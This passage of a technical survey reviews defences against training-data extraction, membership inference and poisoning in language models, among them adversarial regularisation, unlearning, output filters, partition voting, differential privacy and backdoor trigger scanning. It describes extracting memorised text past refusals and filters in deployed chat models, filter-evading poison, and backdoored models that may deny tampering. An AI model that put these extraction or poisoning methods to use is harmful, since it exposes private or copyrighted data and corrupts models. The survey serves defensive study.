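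No published study appears to have measured how adversarial training changes membership inference or extraction in text classifiers or language models. *Empirical Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks on NLP Text Classifiers* (2026) tests membership inference on two sentence-sentiment classifiers, a logistic regression and DistilBERT (a small transformer), but the defences it tests are stronger regularisation and fewer passes over the training data.

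A direct test would fine-tune two copies of a language model on the same records and canaries, using adversarial training for only one copy, and compare how much of that data each leaks. Each record would have to appear equally often in both training runs, because repetition alone increases memorisation.

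## Training a model to withhold or forget memorised text

Adversarial training against altered inputs affects privacy only incidentally. A developer can instead train the model against a simulated attacker who looks for leaks, so that the attacker learns as little as possible. For language models already in use, developers rely on refusal training and output filters, and researchers have tried to make models unlearn what they memorised.

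### A game against membership inference

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, trained classifiers against a simulated membership inference attacker. The attacker is a second neural network, *h*. It receives a record *x*, the correct label *y* and the classifier's prediction *f*(*x*), and outputs the probability that the record was in the training data. Its gain is

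$$G_f(h)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[\log h(x,y,f(x))\bigr]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D'}\bigl[\log\bigl(1-h(x,y,f(x))\bigr)\bigr],$$

where *D* is the training data and *D*′ is a reference set of similar records that the classifier does not learn from. The gain is high when *h* is close to 1 for training records and close to 0 for the others. The classifier minimises its ordinary loss *L* plus the gain of the best attacker, weighted by *λ*:

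$$\min_f\Bigl[L_D(f)+\lambda\max_h G_f(h)\Bigr]$$

Training alternates between improving the attacker network for several steps, while the classifier network stays fixed, and updating the classifier once against that attacker.

The inner search here is over attackers, whereas in Mądry and colleagues' objective it moves away from memorised records. An attacker can exploit a classifier's unusually high confidence on its training records, so this objective penalises the classifier for it.

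If a prediction has density *p* among training records and *p*′ among other records, the best attacker outputs *p*/(*p* + *p*′). The attacker's gain is lowest when the two densities are equal, because this output is then always 0.5. Nasr and colleagues therefore describe the method as a guarantee of membership privacy. But the guarantee holds only if training finds the best attacker and makes the densities equal, and neural network training does not ensure either.

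The tests used shopping records, hospital records and CIFAR-100 photographs. Each cell in the table gives the figure for ordinary training, then the figure for training with the defence. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracies. It shows how often an attacker would be right if half the records were members and the attacker guessed "member" whenever the classifier's prediction was correct.

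| Data and network | Test accuracy | Attack accuracy reported | Accuracy of the simple guess |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping records, four layers | 80.1% → 76.5% | 67.6% → 51.6% | 60% → 58% |
| Hospital records, five layers | 51.9% → 47.5% | 63.0% → 51.0% | 65% → 54% |
| CIFAR-100, AlexNet | 44.7% → 43.6% | 53.2% → 50.7% | 77% → 61% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet | 70.6% → 67.6% | 54.5% → 51.0% | 65% → 56% |

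By the reported measure, the defence reduced the attack almost to random guessing and lowered test accuracy by at most 4.4 percentage points. However, simply guessing that an image was in the training data whenever the classifier labels it correctly beats the reported attack on all four defended networks. For AlexNet, the defended classifier correctly labelled 66.3% of training images and 43.6% of test images, so with equal numbers of each, the guess would be correct for (66.3% + 56.4%)/2 ≈ 61% of images.

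Part of the difference comes from how the study scored its attacker. Its "attack accuracy" is the average probability that the attacker network gave to the correct answer. An attacker that answered 0.51 for every member and 0.49 for every other record would score only 51%, even though its answers would identify every member. The attacker network also seems to have missed an easy signal, since it scored 53.2% on the undefended AlexNet, where the simple guess would have been right 77% of the time.

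The defence reduced leakage, since the simple guess became less accurate in every row. Its advantage over ordinary regularisation is less clear. On the shopping records, one setting of the game and a plain penalty on large weights both gave test accuracy of about 70%. The better of the two attacks would be right 53% of the time against the game and 56% against the penalty. The study reports a much larger gap because it counts only the attack that the game trained against.

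### The same idea in a language model

A language model makes a prediction for every token, and most of those tokens are not private. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, therefore compare the model with a reference one token at a time. They split the fine-tuning data into two random halves, train a reference model on one half and then train the target model on the other. The target's advantage on a token is

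$$A_t=\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Both models learn patterns that occur in both halves, such as the usual format of an address, so these patterns cancel out. A phone number that occurs only in the target's half raises only the target's probability. Training minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_t\Bigl[-\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})+w\max(0,\,A_t-m)\Bigr],$$

where *m* is a permitted margin and *w* is the strength of the penalty. Tokens below the margin train as usual. Above it, the penalty multiplies the training signal by 1 − *w*, so *w* = 0.5 halves the signal, *w* = 1 removes it and a larger value makes the model unlearn the token.

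If every token in a passage of *L* tokens stays within the margin *m*, the target gives the passage at most *e*^(*Lm*) times the probability that the reference gives it. With a margin of zero, which most of the experiments used, the target is then no more likely to produce a phone number than a model that never trained on it. If the reference gives each of the number's five tokens a probability of 10%, the target has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the whole number per attempt.

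Ustaomeroglu and colleagues tested their penalty on student essays with real personal details and on medical cases with made-up patient identifiers, using models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. The penalty removed most of the memorisation with little loss of predictive quality, while most standard regularisers hardly changed how much the models memorised. In another test, they added 20 examples, each containing a random secret number, to a much larger set of ordinary examples. An undefended model with 160 million parameters memorised the secrets almost perfectly. With the penalty, the strongest of four membership measures came close to its value for an untrained model. The penalty doesn't require the developer to mark which tokens are private.

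The tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the defence. The final model also uses only half of the fine-tuning data, though it still did better than rival defences that used all of it. The penalty prevents memorisation during fine-tuning but does not remove text memorised earlier. If the target and the reference start from the same pretrained model, both have memorised that text equally, so it cancels out when they are compared.

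### Refusals hide text that the model still stores

A developer whose model has memorised private text can train it to refuse requests to recite that text. This training lowers the loss on example chats that contain refusals. The model can learn to refuse in similar chats while the parameters that store the text stay almost unchanged, just as a backdoor can survive clean fine-tuning.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, showed how much memorised text can remain in a model after conversational training. They searched nine terabytes of public text for exact copies of passages of at least 50 tokens from the output of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model ChatGPT used at the time. In a baseline test with short random prompts, 0.02% of the model's output tokens belonged to such a copy. The figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related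 model without conversational training, was 0.85%, so the chat model looked about 40 times safer on this test.

An attack that disrupted the model's chat behaviour recovered more than 10,000 different training passages for $200 worth of queries. The team checked 15,000 outputs and found memorised personal details in 16.9% of them. The true leak is probably larger, because the team's collection of public text covered only part of the training data. When the team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, it found copies of 150, compared with 70 in its own collection.

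The team then took the 1,000 longest passages it had recovered and gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of each passage. The chat model completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, while the instruct model completed 75%. Yet the chat model had produced all 1,000 passages under attack, so it must have stored the text it failed to complete. Pretraining takes far longer than chat training, which may explain why the model forgot so little.

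A developer who ran the standard extraction test only on the chat model would have concluded that it had memorised very little. Testing the pretrained model avoids this mistake, but outsiders usually can't access it.

OpenAI worked with the team to mitigate the attack, which had not worked on any other deployed model the team tried. However, blocking one attack does not remove the stored text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the later, published version of the study, describes two attacks that undo safety training, this one and another that fine-tunes the model. The team used them to recover thousands of training examples from popular proprietary models.

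### Filters that block exact copies

An output filter compares the model's output with the training data, so it can block memorised text even when the model does not refuse. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a strict filter in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* to see what would still get through. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, the model has to choose a different token.

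To make the check fast, they stored the sequences in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one. Leaving out rarer sequences reduced the table for an 800-gigabyte dataset from 40.5 to 1.6 gigabytes. In the main experiments, the table held only sequences that occurred at least ten times. Models mostly memorise repeated text, but this threshold does not protect a private record that occurs only once.

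They tested GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, giving each model 50 tokens of a training passage and comparing its continuation with the original. They measured overlap in short word sequences with BLEU, which ranges from 0 to 1, and counted any score above 0.75 as a near-copy. Even without the filter, they found up to twice as much memorisation with this looser definition as with exact matching. The threshold is approximate, and some of these near-copies might not look copied to a human reader.

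The filter made the outputs less similar to the training text, but some remained close copies because the model had changed only about one token in ten. Outputs passed the exact-match filter when the model misspelled a word, changed punctuation or replaced "and" with "&". This happened without any instruction to evade the filter, because the next most likely token is often a trivial variant of the blocked one. Such changes may matter little to an attacker, since a phone number with different spacing is just as useful.

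Exact matching can also miss short private details. A phone number can be shorter than ten tokens, so a model that gives the number in a newly worded sentence may never complete a sequence in the table. Checking shorter sequences would catch more of these cases but would also block many common phrases.

Ippolito and colleagues found similar failures in GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, which had an option to block suggestions that matched about 150 characters of public code. With the option on, Copilot still produced near-copies, sometimes when prompted with unmodified text from a public dataset. The team sent its paper to GitHub and OpenAI before submitting it.

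### Whole books from deployed models

Deployed assistants combine refusal training with filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such systems between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They tried to extract 13 books, most of which the open model Llama 3.1 70B was known to have heavily memorised. In the main experiments, they supplied only a short opening passage from each book. They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words that followed the book's order.

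The table shows what they recovered from the first *Harry Potter* novel.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Whether the team had to get past a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | Yes |

These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the models, because each comes from a single run with settings the team had adjusted to that model. The book is also an extreme case, and most experiments recovered at most 10% of a book. However, the team recovered more than 94% of four books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including two still in copyright in the United States. The extraction failed for a novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data cutoffs, which supports the view that the other text came from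 memory.

GPT-4.1's figure of 4.0% is low partly because the model refused to continue past the end of the first chapter. A more intensive procedure, which supplied more text from the books, recovered more from the same model, so 4.0% is a lower limit on what it had memorised.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four developers on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface, though the researchers do not link this to their findings. On 9 December, when the 90-day disclosure period ended, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The results apply to particular versions in 2025, and newer models would need their own tests.

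Memorised text can also matter in court, even if the model never shows it to users. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that memorised text inside a model can itself be an infringing copy. Under that reasoning, an output filter would not be enough to avoid infringement.

### Unlearning and relearning

Unlearning methods train a model further to make it lose particular knowledge. The simplest, gradient ascent, raises the loss on the text to be forgotten, while ordinary training on other text preserves the model's general abilities. Sheshadri and colleagues added latent adversarial training, which they had also used against backdoors. For unlearning, a simulated attacker perturbs the model's activations to bring the unwanted text back, and the model learns to suppress it anyway.

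One of their experiments tried to make the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat forget the *Harry Potter* books. Ordinary unlearning trained the model away from the original text and towards a rewritten version without the books' distinctive details. The team then measured the model's familiarity with the books in several ways, including attempts to recover the knowledge. With questions in Spanish, the familiarity score fell from 0.683 to 0.038 after ordinary unlearning and to 0.012 after unlearning with latent attacks. When the prompt contained a summary of the books, the score fell from 0.575 to 0.116 with the ordinary method and to 0.039 with latent attacks. Accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 46.7% to 45.6% with the ordinary method and to 43.9% with latent attacks.

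A model that has only learned to suppress knowledge can also score low, so these scores do not show that the knowledge is gone. To test for suppressed knowledge, the team first tried to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, using two methods, gradient ascent and RMU, which redirects the activations that hazardous text produces. It then retrained the unlearned model for up to 20 steps on two examples from the text to be forgotten and recorded its best score on multiple-choice questions. On average, this restored 74.7% of the lost performance after ordinary unlearning and 59.9% after unlearning with latent attacks.

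The next table shows two of the comparisons. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Subject and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining on two examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, gradient ascent | 62.5% | 37.4% | 63.0% |
| Biology, gradient ascent with latent attacks | 62.5% | 26.9% | 55.4% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU | 43.2% | 28.4% | 35.0% |
| Cybersecurity, RMU with latent attacks | 43.2% | 24.4% | 31.0% |

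Using latent attacks during unlearning was an improvement, since the model scored lower both before and after retraining. But the attacks did not slow relearning in these two comparisons. In biology, retraining added 28.5 percentage points with latent attacks and 25.6 without them. In cybersecurity, it added 6.6 points either way. Retraining restored a smaller share of the lost performance with latent attacks because unlearning had removed more performance.

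Two examples cannot contain the answers to a broad set of biology questions, so most of the restored performance must have come from knowledge still in the model. Both kinds of unlearning had therefore hidden much of what they appeared to remove.

Personal records might be easier to erase than facts about biology. A model can learn a biology fact from many documents, while someone's phone number may occur in only one, so less training has to be undone. To check this with a similar retraining test, a tester could make a model unlearn a set of customer records, retrain it on two of them and see whether it produces a third customer's phone number. If it does so far more often than a model that never trained on the records, the unlearning had only hidden the number. Otherwise, the number may be gone, but a stronger attack might still recover it.

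Until unlearning passes such tests against strong attacks, a developer should assume a model still stores any record it has memorised. To be sure a model has learned nothing from a record, the developer has to train it without that record, starting from a version that was never trained on it.

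## Limiting the influence of each document

Developers usually don't know which training records are harmful, so they can't simply leave them out. Adversarial training addresses this by simulating an attack, and it protects the model only as well as the simulation matches the real attack. Developers can instead screen, rewrite or restrict every document in the same way, whatever its author intended. Adversarial training has to be judged against these defences, because the strongest of them come with proofs that also cover attacks nobody has thought of yet.

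### Filtering and deduplication

Filters catch poisoned examples that look out of place. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) confirmed that two common checks stop standard poisoning attacks: a language model that reviews the examples, and a search for unusually frequent words. They then created poisoned data that contains almost nothing for a filter to detect. They told a model to love a certain country, person or religion, had it write short answers to 52,000 ordinary prompts, and deleted every answer that referred to the target. One remaining example just converts a temperature to Fahrenheit.

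Models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the target. In one test, the researchers asked Qwen3-14B to name its favourite person, religion and so on, in 50 variants. The attack success rate was 96% when the target was Ronald Reagan and 12% when it was Catholicism, compared with 0% after training on clean answers. The attack survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one that used a reviewer that knew exactly how the attack worked and another that paraphrased every answer.

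The poison is hard to filter because each example contains very little of it. The researchers trained a classifier to tell clean answers from four kinds of poisoned ones, and it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Suppose a turn of phrase appears in 50% of clean answers and 52% of poisoned ones. That difference is too small to classify a single answer, but over 52,000 answers it amounts to about 1,040 extra appearances, or nine standard deviations, and training adds up the effect of all of them.

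This attack suits someone who supplies a whole fine-tuning dataset better than an outsider who controls a few web pages. In the main tests, every example was poisoned. Success also depended on the proportion of poisoned examples rather than their number, unlike in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000.

Another kind of filter drops the examples with the highest loss, on the theory that models learn poison more slowly than normal data. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on Llama 7B with 10,000 examples, 1% of them poisoned. Dropping half the data removed 48% of the poison, about what random deletion would achieve. The poison taught the model to refuse certain requests, and the paper suggests that refusals had low loss because the model could already refuse. Yang and colleagues found the same weakness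 in image classifiers, where dropping images with high loss or low confidence mostly removed clean ones and missed the poisons that made the attack work.

Deduplication is meant to reduce memorisation, which grows quickly with repetition. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) put the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers into the fine-tuning data of Gemma 2 2B between one and 50 times. When an attacker supplied the text that came before a detail, the model output none of the details that had appeared once, 36% of those that appeared five times and 90% of those that appeared ten times. Removing the extra copies would therefore have prevented nearly all of this leakage.

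But deduplication compares passages, so it can miss a secret that recurs in otherwise different ones, such as a phone number that a company gives in hundreds of separate letters. It can miss poisoned documents for the same reason. Each of the 250 gibberish documents opened with different normal text, and the prose poisons of Hu and colleagues came in 50 styles.

### Rewriting every example

A developer who can't tell which training examples are poisoned can rewrite every example. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter language model to do this before fine-tuning. For each example, their system finds the three most similar passages in a collection of harmless texts and shows them to the model as samples of safe phrasing.

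The experiments covered five backdoors in four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. Each training set had 400 poisoned and 400 harmless examples, and the backdoors made the models comply with harmful requests. The attack success rate was the share of triggered requests that the model did not refuse. Rewriting lowered the average rate from 74.6% to 30.7%, which the paper calls a 58.8% improvement in safety. That figure is the relative fall, (74.6 − 30.7)/74.6. Most of the benefit came from rewriting itself, since the same rewriter without the harmless passages lowered the rate to 40.2%.

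The defence also helped against poison without a trigger. When 2% of 5,000 training examples were harmful, the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 72.0% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Rewriting reduced it to 33.4%, while with plain paraphrasing it was 73.3%. Average scores on seven general benchmarks did not fall.

Running time rose by 38.5%, from 4.68 to 6.48 minutes, for one attack on one model. That figure would not hold for pretraining. The rewriter took 1.13 minutes to process the 800 examples once, while training took 4.38 minutes for five passes, or about 0.9 minutes per pass. If these speeds carried over, a developer who trains on each document only once would spend more time rewriting than training.

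Halloran and Bhatt prove that showing the rewriter harmless passages makes a harmless result more likely. The proof assumes that such passages are more likely in a harmless context than in a malicious one, and does not show how large the improvement is. They also did not test an attacker who knows about the rewriter.

Such an attacker could write poison that looks harmless, which might pass because the rewriter is instructed to remove harmful content. A technical note that pairs a command with a file path, as in the attack of Hu and colleagues, would keep its meaning in any faithful rewrite. A topic used as a trigger would survive even if every word changed. The attacker could also hide instructions to the rewriter in the document, or plant text in the collection of harmless passages. Draganov and colleagues have shown that one kind of poison survives a complete paraphrase, although they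 used a different rewriter.

### Training many models and letting them vote

Partition voting gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the poison looks like. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) assigns each training example to one of many separate shards by hashing only that example's content. The developer trains one model on each shard, and the models vote on every answer.

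An inserted document lands in one shard, so it can change at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has *n*₁ votes and the runner-up *n*₂, then *m* inserted documents cannot change the result as long as

$$n_1-n_2\;\ge\;2m+1.$$

For 250 documents, the lead must be at least 501 votes, or 500 if the winner also wins ties. Even if all the models agree, a lead of 500 requires 500 models. If 80% vote for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, the lead is 60% of the votes, and the developer needs 501/0.6 = 835 models. Editing an existing document counts as one deletion and one insertion, which can affect two shards, so protecting against 250 edited pages requires a lead of about 1,000.

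The developer can use this guarantee without having clean data. If the lead is large enough, removing any 250 documents, including the poisoned ones, would not change the answer. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the method also protects against backdoors if the trigger does not affect models trained on clean data.

The difficulty is that each model sees only a small part of the data. For handwritten digits, which are easy to learn from few examples, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half of the test images even if an attacker inserted more than 500 training images. For the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, the guarantee held for up to nine inserted images. With 501 shards, each CIFAR-10 model would have about 100 training photographs, or ten per class.

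The same division works very poorly for pretraining. Souly and colleagues' largest corpus had 260 billion tokens, so each of 501 shards would have about 519 million. At their ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, while the full corpus is enough for one with 13 billion. Training larger models on the same shards would not replace the missing data, and all 501 models would have to run for every answer. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) includes a similar objection, that these methods can require thousands of models and thousands of times more data than one classifier needs.

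*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on what any defence can achieve. If the conjecture is right, partition voting comes within a constant factor of that limit, so a much stronger guarantee of this kind may not exist.

Generated text poses a further problem because a vote on one token affects every later token. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore distinguishes between stability, which means that poison cannot change any token of the answer, and validity, which means that poison cannot produce a particular harmful answer. Validity is easier to guarantee and is often what matters.

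Suppose 100 models vote on a token, with 60 votes for A, 40 for B and none for a harmful token H. Ten poisoned examples can tie A and B, so the answer is not very stable. But to produce H, the attacker must get it more votes than either A or B, which takes 34 poisoned examples, more than three times as many as a tie needs. With only 33, H has 33 votes, and the other 67 leave A or B with at least 34.

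Ghitu and Wicker certified agents' tool calls against changes in up to 0.5% of the training data. In some settings, they could guarantee validity for more than 90% of cases over 20 or more tokens, but only against nine poisoned examples. Measured protection was better than the guarantees might suggest. Voting cut the success rate of practical backdoor attacks from 40–48% to below 6%. They name slow generation as an open problem. Training only part of each model speeds this up but weakens the guarantee.

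### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy needs only one model, because it limits the influence of each record during training. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, state the usual definition. Let *M* be a training algorithm that uses random noise, and let *D* and *D*′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible trained models,

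$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta.$$

Under differential privacy, one record can make any outcome at most *e*^ε times as likely, plus a small added probability δ. Google pretrained VaultGemma, an open language model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where each record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. Since *e*² ≈ 7.4, one sequence can make an outcome at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ.

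Since *S* can be any set of models, the inequality applies to both extraction and poisoning. For extraction, let *S* contain the models that reveal a certain phone number. If training without the sequence produces such a model once in a million times, training with it does so at most about 7.4 times in a million. For poisoning, *S* contains the models with a certain backdoor, and an attacker who adds one sequence can raise the probability of producing such a model by at most the same factor. The inequality also limits membership inference. An attacker who wrongly flags 1% of unseen sequences as training data can correctly flag at most about 7.4% of the training sequences.

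Developers usually achieve this with clipping and noise. Each training step works as follows:

1. The algorithm draws a random batch, in which every sequence has the same small chance of appearing.
2. It computes a separate gradient for each sequence. If a gradient is longer than a limit *C*, the algorithm shortens it to *C* without changing its direction.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every coordinate.
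4. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to update the model.

With *B* sequences in the batch, gradients *gᵢ*, and *z* a vector of independent standard normal noise, the update direction is

$$\tilde g=\frac1B\Bigl[\sum_{i}g_i\,\min\Bigl(1,\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Bigr)+\sigma C z\Bigr].$$

If gradients are clipped to a maximum length of 1, for example, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping keeps an unusual sequence from dominating the update, and the added noise makes the sequence's remaining effect hard to detect.

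VaultGemma's training used a noise level σ of about 0.61, so the noise in any one direction was typically smaller than the largest contribution a single sequence could make. Much of the remaining protection came from choosing batches at random, because a given sequence had less than a one in ten thousand chance of appearing in any particular batch. The batches averaged about 518,000 sequences. Private training needs very large batches because what many sequences have in common adds up over the batch, while the amount of noise stays the same.

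### Why the guarantee runs out

An attacker who plants several sequences can use the limit several times over. Applying the definition once for each of *k* sequences gives

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

The table shows both parts of this limit for VaultGemma's values.

| Sequences that differ | Outcome at most this many times as likely | Added probability |
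| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.00000000011 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 0.0000004 |
| 10 | 490 million | 0.008 |
| 12 | 26 billion | 0.46 |
| 13 | 200 billion | 3.4 |

With 13 or more sequences, the limit is at least 1, so it excludes no possible probability. A looser textbook version of the formula replaces the last term with *k*e^((*k*−1)ε)δ, which already exceeds 1 at 12 sequences. The 250 gibberish documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which would fill more than 400 sequences. Keeping the combined ε at 2 for 400 sequences would require an ε of 0.005 per sequence, and therefore far more noise.

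The same weakness affects repeated private data. Sinha and colleagues treat repeated sequences as separate records, and their training mixture could include a document up to seven times. With seven copies, the limit on the increase is a factor of about 1.2 million. That still protects a secret that is hard to guess. If a model trained without the data had a one in ten billion chance of producing a certain ten-digit number, the limit on that chance with seven copies would be about 1.4 in 10,000. But a person whose number appears in 13 sequences has no guarantee.

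### Measured resistance

An attack can fail even when the guarantee no longer rules it out. Ma and colleagues attacked small private regression models, in one case to make a model rate a poor wine as a good one. Their attacks worked better with more poisoned items and with a larger ε, as the theory predicts. The wine attack, which controlled 100 of 1,598 training examples, was effective at ε = 1. The attacks still fell short of the theoretical limit, but the gap narrowed as ε grew. Either the limit is too pessimistic, because it ignores how the model learns, or stronger attacks exist.

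In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that clipping gradients and adding noise can help even when they are too weak to give a meaningful privacy guarantee. Poisoned examples tend to have unusually large gradients, which clipping shrinks. On a simple classifier of shopping records, an attacker with a single poisoned example succeeded against 46.58% of targets. Strict clipping cut this to 9.33%, and looser clipping with a little noise to 8.97%.

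With several poisoned examples, the attacker succeeded more than 94% of the time against any amount of clipping, although the strictest clipping raised the number of examples needed from about one to more than five. Clipping limits the size of each gradient, but several poisoned gradients that point the same way still add up. Stronger noise lowered the success rate to 7.14%, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy by about three quarters. Yang and colleagues report that gradient matching, the attack that Geiping and colleagues simulated in their defence, has also worked against private training.

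The evidence on extraction is more encouraging. In their main experiment, Noor and colleagues fine-tuned four models on 800 email addresses and phone numbers that appeared between one and 50 times. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with clipping alone and with private training at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows how many times details had to appear before the attacker could recover at least half of them. The last two columns give accuracy on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where guessing scores about 33%.

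| Model | Appearances, ordinary training | Appearances, clipping only | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, private training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | More than 50 | More than 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

With private training, the attacker recovered nothing in 9,600 attempts, even when a detail had appeared 50 times. The attacker also recovered nothing when drawing ten random samples per detail. By the group formula, the guarantee at these settings becomes meaningless once a detail appears four times, so the measured protection was much stronger than the guarantee.

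Clipping alone was unreliable. In Gemma 3, it raised the share of details recovered at 50 appearances from 61.7% to 83.3%.

Part of the protection probably came from the private models learning less overall, since two of them lost more than 20 percentage points on the sentence test. The team used the same learning rate and number of passes for every method. With its own settings, private training might have kept more accuracy and memorised more. The attacks were also fairly simple. Al Mamun and colleagues used deliberate poisoning to expose a secret, and their attack likewise ranked the secret first only when ε was infinite.

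### What VaultGemma gained and lost

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma on roughly a million passages from its training data, giving it 50 tokens from each and comparing the next 50 it generated with the original. They found no exact or near copies, while every Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised some of its data. This is strong evidence about typical passages but weaker evidence about text that appears many times on the web, since a random sample contains little of it and the privacy guarantee doesn't cover it.

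The loss of ability was large. The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a newer model of similar size, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

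Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training currently produces models about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 comes from VaultGemma's older Gemma 2 training recipe rather than from private training. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma's average factual accuracy on science topics was 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2.

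Private pretraining doesn't protect data that a developer adds later. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without privacy protections in a November 2026 study, the attacker recovered 45.8% of the details that had appeared 50 times. Private fine-tuning also doesn't protect what a model memorised during ordinary pretraining. The study still used VaultGemma as its example of a privately pretrained model, and no newer one appears to have replaced it.

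### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The goldfish loss, which Hans and coauthors proposed in 2024, is a much cheaper way to limit memorisation. Ordinary training computes the loss on every token. The goldfish loss leaves out a fixed fraction, such as one token in four, so the model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage. Let *mₜ* be 0 for the tokens left out and 1 for the others. Training then minimises

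$$-\frac{1}{\sum_t m_t}\sum_t m_t\,\log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

To reproduce a 50-token passage, the model has to guess about 12 tokens. If it guesses each one correctly half the time, it gets all 12 right about once in 4,000 attempts, even if it has learned the rest perfectly.

Training must leave out the same tokens in every copy of a passage. If the tokens were chosen at random for each copy, only about one in a million would remain untrained after ten copies. A hash of the preceding tokens therefore determines which tokens to leave out.

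This works less well for short secrets. With one token in four left out, a five-token phone number has a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of containing no gap. If the number appears after different sentences, the hash also puts the gaps in different places, and the model can eventually learn all of it. The method doesn't provide a guarantee like differential privacy does, and membership inference can still use the tokens that remain in the loss. It is also a poor defence against poisoning, because three quarters of a poisoned document still trains the model, and an attacker can move the gaps by varying the wording.

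## Testing a model for backdoors

Limits on each document's influence, such as partition voting and private training, help only someone who controls the training. Someone who downloads a finished model can only test it, usually without knowing the trigger, the planted behaviour or whether the model has a backdoor at all. The possible tests depend on whether the tester can only send prompts or also has the model's parameters.

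### Trying candidate triggers

In behavioural red-teaming, people or an auditor model send prompts and look for bad answers. This needs no access to the parameters, but ordinary prompts almost never contain a rare trigger. An auditor model can cover more topics than a person. With the right prompts, some compromised models have output text stating that they were tampered with, though an attacker could presumably train a model to output a denial instead.

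A more systematic approach is to try candidate triggers one at a time. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned backdoors into about 800 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. They inserted about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger, one at a time, into about 150 prompts each, then ranked the candidates by how often the bad behaviour followed. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

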